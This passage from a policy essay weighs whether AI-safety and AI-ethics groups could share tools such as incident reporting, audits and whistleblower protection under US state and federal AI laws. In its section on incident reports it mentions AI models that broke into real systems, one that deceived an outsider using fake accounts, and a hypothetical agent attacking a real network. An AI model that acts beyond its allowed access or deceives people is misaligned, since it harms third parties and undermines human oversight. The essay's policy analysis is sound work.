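By their definitions, the campaign against the federal ban was an example of coexistence. Its members listed their separate concerns and only had to agree on opposing the ban. A coalition can stop a bill this way, but people writing a bill have to decide which harms it covers.

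### What three state laws cover

California, New York and Illinois have already made that decision for frontier developers. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) gives the details for New York, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) gives those for Illinois.

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days (24 hours if someone is in imminent danger), protect some whistleblowers |
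| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 |

New York's heaviest duties, like California's, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California's law covers only models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, so it leaves out the makers of most nudification apps. A powerful model trained efficiently could also fall below that threshold.

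The definition of harm excludes even more. In California, a risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack by an unsupervised model, or a model escaping control. If criminals used a chatbot to steal $2 billion through a million separate scams, no single incident would be large enough. Software that unfairly rejected 100,000 job applicants would not count either.

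### Reports, audits, whistleblowers and lawsuits

These laws use tools that could help people worried about either kind of harm. One is incident reporting, in which a developer tells an official body what went wrong so that others can prevent it from happening again. In California, developers report to the Office of Emergency Services, which must also let the public report incidents. A wider definition of an incident could cover deaths linked to chatbots, large frauds and sexual deepfakes of children, as well as break-ins by AI agents and attempts to evade human control.

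California's current definition of a critical incident misses many warnings of catastrophe too. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, or if the model deceived its own developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The Claude models that broke into real systems in 2026 injured nobody, and the one that used fake accounts deceived an outsider, so Anthropic probably would not have had to report any of those cases. People worried about catastrophe therefore have their own reason to want a broader definition.

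An independent audit can test a product or check whether a company keeps its promises. New York City has required audits of hiring software since 2023. An auditor compares how often the software selects people of different races and sexes. If it selects 40% of white applicants and 28% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.7, below the 0.8 that American regulators have traditionally treated as a warning sign. The federal FRONTIER Act requires an annual check that a large developer follows its own safety framework, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Roughly the five largest developers would also have to hire a licensed outside body for continuous assessment, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

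Most frameworks have no threshold for discrimination, so an auditor who checks only whether a developer kept its promises could approve one whose model was badly biased. A joint audit would need a list of tests that the company did not write, covering flattery and bias as well as hacking and help with weapons. An audit rule may also have little effect if companies can decide that it does not apply to them, as they can in New York City. In 2024 Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers there and found that only 18 had published an audit.

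Whistleblower protection helps reveal what a company has chosen not to report, by forbidding the employer to retaliate against a worker who gives information to an official or a manager. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to deal with critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. An engineer who found that the company had hidden evidence of a chatbot encouraging suicide would have to rely on California's general employment law, which mainly protects people who report illegal conduct. Extending SB 53's protection to reports of any serious danger to the public would help both the safety staff and the engineer. The FRONTIER Act as introduced gave whistleblowers no way to report violations, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

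Liability law lets victims sue AI companies for damages. Megan Garcia sued the maker of a chatbot over the death of her 14-year-old son, and a firm could sue if an AI agent broke into its network. Lawsuits are a weaker defence against catastrophe, partly because a company cannot pay more than it owns. If a developer worth $100 billion caused $1 trillion in damage, it could pay at most a tenth. Compulsory insurance would help with large disasters because insurers would inspect what they covered, but no insurer could pay for human extinction.

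### One form for two incidents

Incident reporting is probably the easiest of these tools to share, because adding another kind of harm to a form takes little work. Suppose a teenager dies after months of conversations with a company's chatbot, and in the same month one of the company's AI agents breaks into a stranger's server during a test. The company could report both incidents on the same form.

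| Question | Chatbot-linked death | Agent's break-in |
|---|---|---|
| What happened, and who was harmed? | A 15-year-old user died by suicide | An agent copied passwords from a software firm |
| How did the developer find out? | The parents wrote to the company | The firm traced the attack |
| What was the system supposed to do? | Help with homework | Attack a simulated network |
| What did it do instead? | Discussed methods of suicide | Attacked a real network |
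| Which safeguards were active? | A self-harm filter that weakened in long conversations | None, because testers had removed them |
| Did anyone miss a warning? | The filter flagged 60 messages, but nobody read them | The agent wrote that the target might be real, but nobody was watching |
| Who else could be at risk? | Other teenagers in long conversations | Targets of 40 other tests with the same settings |
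| What has the company done? | Sent flagged conversations to trained staff | Stopped the tests and warned the firm |

The answers show that in both cases the company's systems had recorded a warning that no one read in time. Separate investigations could miss this shared failure. An official who saw it in 30 reports from one developer would have a reason to inspect how that developer handles alarms, whatever the products were.

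Today the two cases would probably be reported to different places or not at all. Neither seems to meet SB 53's definition of a critical incident. From July 2027, California's separate law on companion chatbots requires operators to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, but that count leaves out the cases where this safeguard failed.

A shared form could combine the existing deadlines. The company would send a short notice within 72 hours and a full report within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if people were still in danger. One office would receive the form and pass the first case to health officials and the second to cybersecurity officials. The public version would leave out names and private conversations.

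The rule for when companies must file a report is harder to write. If they had to report every conversation that showed signs of suicidal planning, OpenAI alone might file more than a million reports a week. A narrower rule would require reports of deaths and serious injuries that the company has reason to connect with its product, and of any unauthorized entry into a computer system. A report should not count as an admission of guilt, since someone who died may have talked to a chatbot that did not contribute to the death.

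### Bodies that already bring the camps together

The *International AI Safety Report* gives governments a shared account of the evidence. More than 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations nominated experts to advise on it. Agreement is easier because the report makes no policy recommendations. The second edition, published in 2026, covers fraud, sexual deepfakes and effects on jobs as well as biological weapons and loss of control. The first edition, published in January 2025, also had a section on bias, but the second, which concentrates on newly emerging risks, does not. Researchers who study discrimination have reason to question how much a joint report helps them if its editors can drop their subject.

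The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI tries to bring researchers from both fields together. It held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, and its president is Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long warned about loss of control. Roytburg and Miller addressed their study of the divided co-author network to the association's members. Nobody has yet shown that the association changes how people work. Researchers could test this by checking whether conference attendees later write more papers with colleagues from the other field.

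### The case against an alliance

People who work on present harms have good reason to fear that safety groups will use them. Trippenbach and colleagues, for example, hope to turn concern about jobs and children into support for laws against catastrophic risks. If the resulting law covers only catastrophe, bereaved parents will have supplied public support and got little in return. The September 2026 letter shows how this could happen. Its signatories call their standards for advanced AI the minimum they expect, but put new rules on children's chatbots among other measures that "deserve Congress’s attention". Several of the groups that signed also campaign for those rules separately.

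A related fear is that safety groups will trade away other people's protections. The draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have overridden more state laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project as saying the draft would give up child-safety, civil-rights and consumer laws "for nothing in return". The sponsors later narrowed the draft, so opposition from outside the safety community worked.

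Some ethics researchers object to working with safety researchers. Bristow and colleagues report complaints that safety researchers come from a narrow, privileged group, help companies recruit, and have treated work on discrimination as "pet issues". Someone who believes this may think a joint letter lends respectability to people who should be losing influence.

People on the safety side worry that a long list of harms would draw attention away from the most serious ones. A company could pass 195 items of a 200-item audit and advertise the score, even if one of the five failures concerned biological weapons. Roytburg and Miller use the term "Scoping Argument" for the complaint that ethics researchers' calls for justice or inclusion are often too vague for engineers to carry out. Covering more harms could also lose votes. Cruz blamed the defeat of his ban partly on people who wanted to "mandate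 woke AI", and a Republican who would support tests for weapons might vote against the same bill if it also required tests for racial bias.

Members of these coalitions can also have incompatible aims. Some want to stop superintelligence altogether, others want fairer products, and others want fewer AI products of any kind. Because their remedies conflict, as described earlier, they would disagree about open models and how much power to give a central regulator.

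These objections are strong against a merged movement with a single list of priorities, but much weaker against cooperation in which each group keeps its own aims. Groups can defend the states' power to legislate without agreeing on which laws the states should pass. They can use the same incident report form or support the same whistleblower law, because protecting one worker doesn't leave another exposed. Joint audits are possible if each kind of test has its own budget and pass mark, so that a good result on bias can't hide a bad one on weapons.

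Groups can also make betrayal less likely by agreeing in advance what they will refuse. For example, safety groups could promise to oppose any federal bill that removes state civil-rights or child-safety laws, and consumer groups could promise to oppose any that removes requirements to report loss of control. They would learn whether such a promise holds only when a group had to reject a bill it otherwise wanted.

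### What could accelerationists accept?

Accelerationists object most to rules written specially for AI and to officials who can stop a release. Many accept laws that apply to everyone. Alliance for the Future (2025), a lobby group, praised the federal ban for pausing new AI laws while keeping "existing, technology-neutral protections". Sacks favours product liability.

Incident reporting fits both positions fairly well. American companies that sell consumer goods already have to tell a federal regulator promptly about defects that could cause serious injury, so a similar duty for AI products would extend a familiar rule. Reporting could also make lawsuits easier to bring, because a firm cannot sue over a break-in if it never learns whose AI agent was responsible. Accelerationists who prefer lawsuits to licences therefore have a reason to support it, especially if small companies are exempt.

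A common form would also address part of Altman's complaint about 50 sets of regulations. States could keep different laws but accept the same form and deadlines, much as universities with different standards can accept the same application. Whistleblower protection should be acceptable to anyone who distrusts large companies as much as large governments. Compulsory audits would be harder to agree on, and Sacks and Andreessen would probably reject audits that could delay a release.

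The main obstacle is disagreement over whether a federal law should replace state laws. The industry wants it to, but most of the coalition will accept only a federal minimum that states can exceed. Senators have looked for a compromise. A draft from September 2026 would override state laws, but it would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, has since asked the new Congress to set AI safety standards, according to Dille (2026) in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*.

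Both sides have a reason to bargain. Accelerationists have twice failed to get a ban on state AI laws when they offered nothing in exchange. The coalition's allies will control Congress from January 2027, but Trump can veto their bills, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. So a national law will probably need support from some people who think its authors exaggerate the danger.
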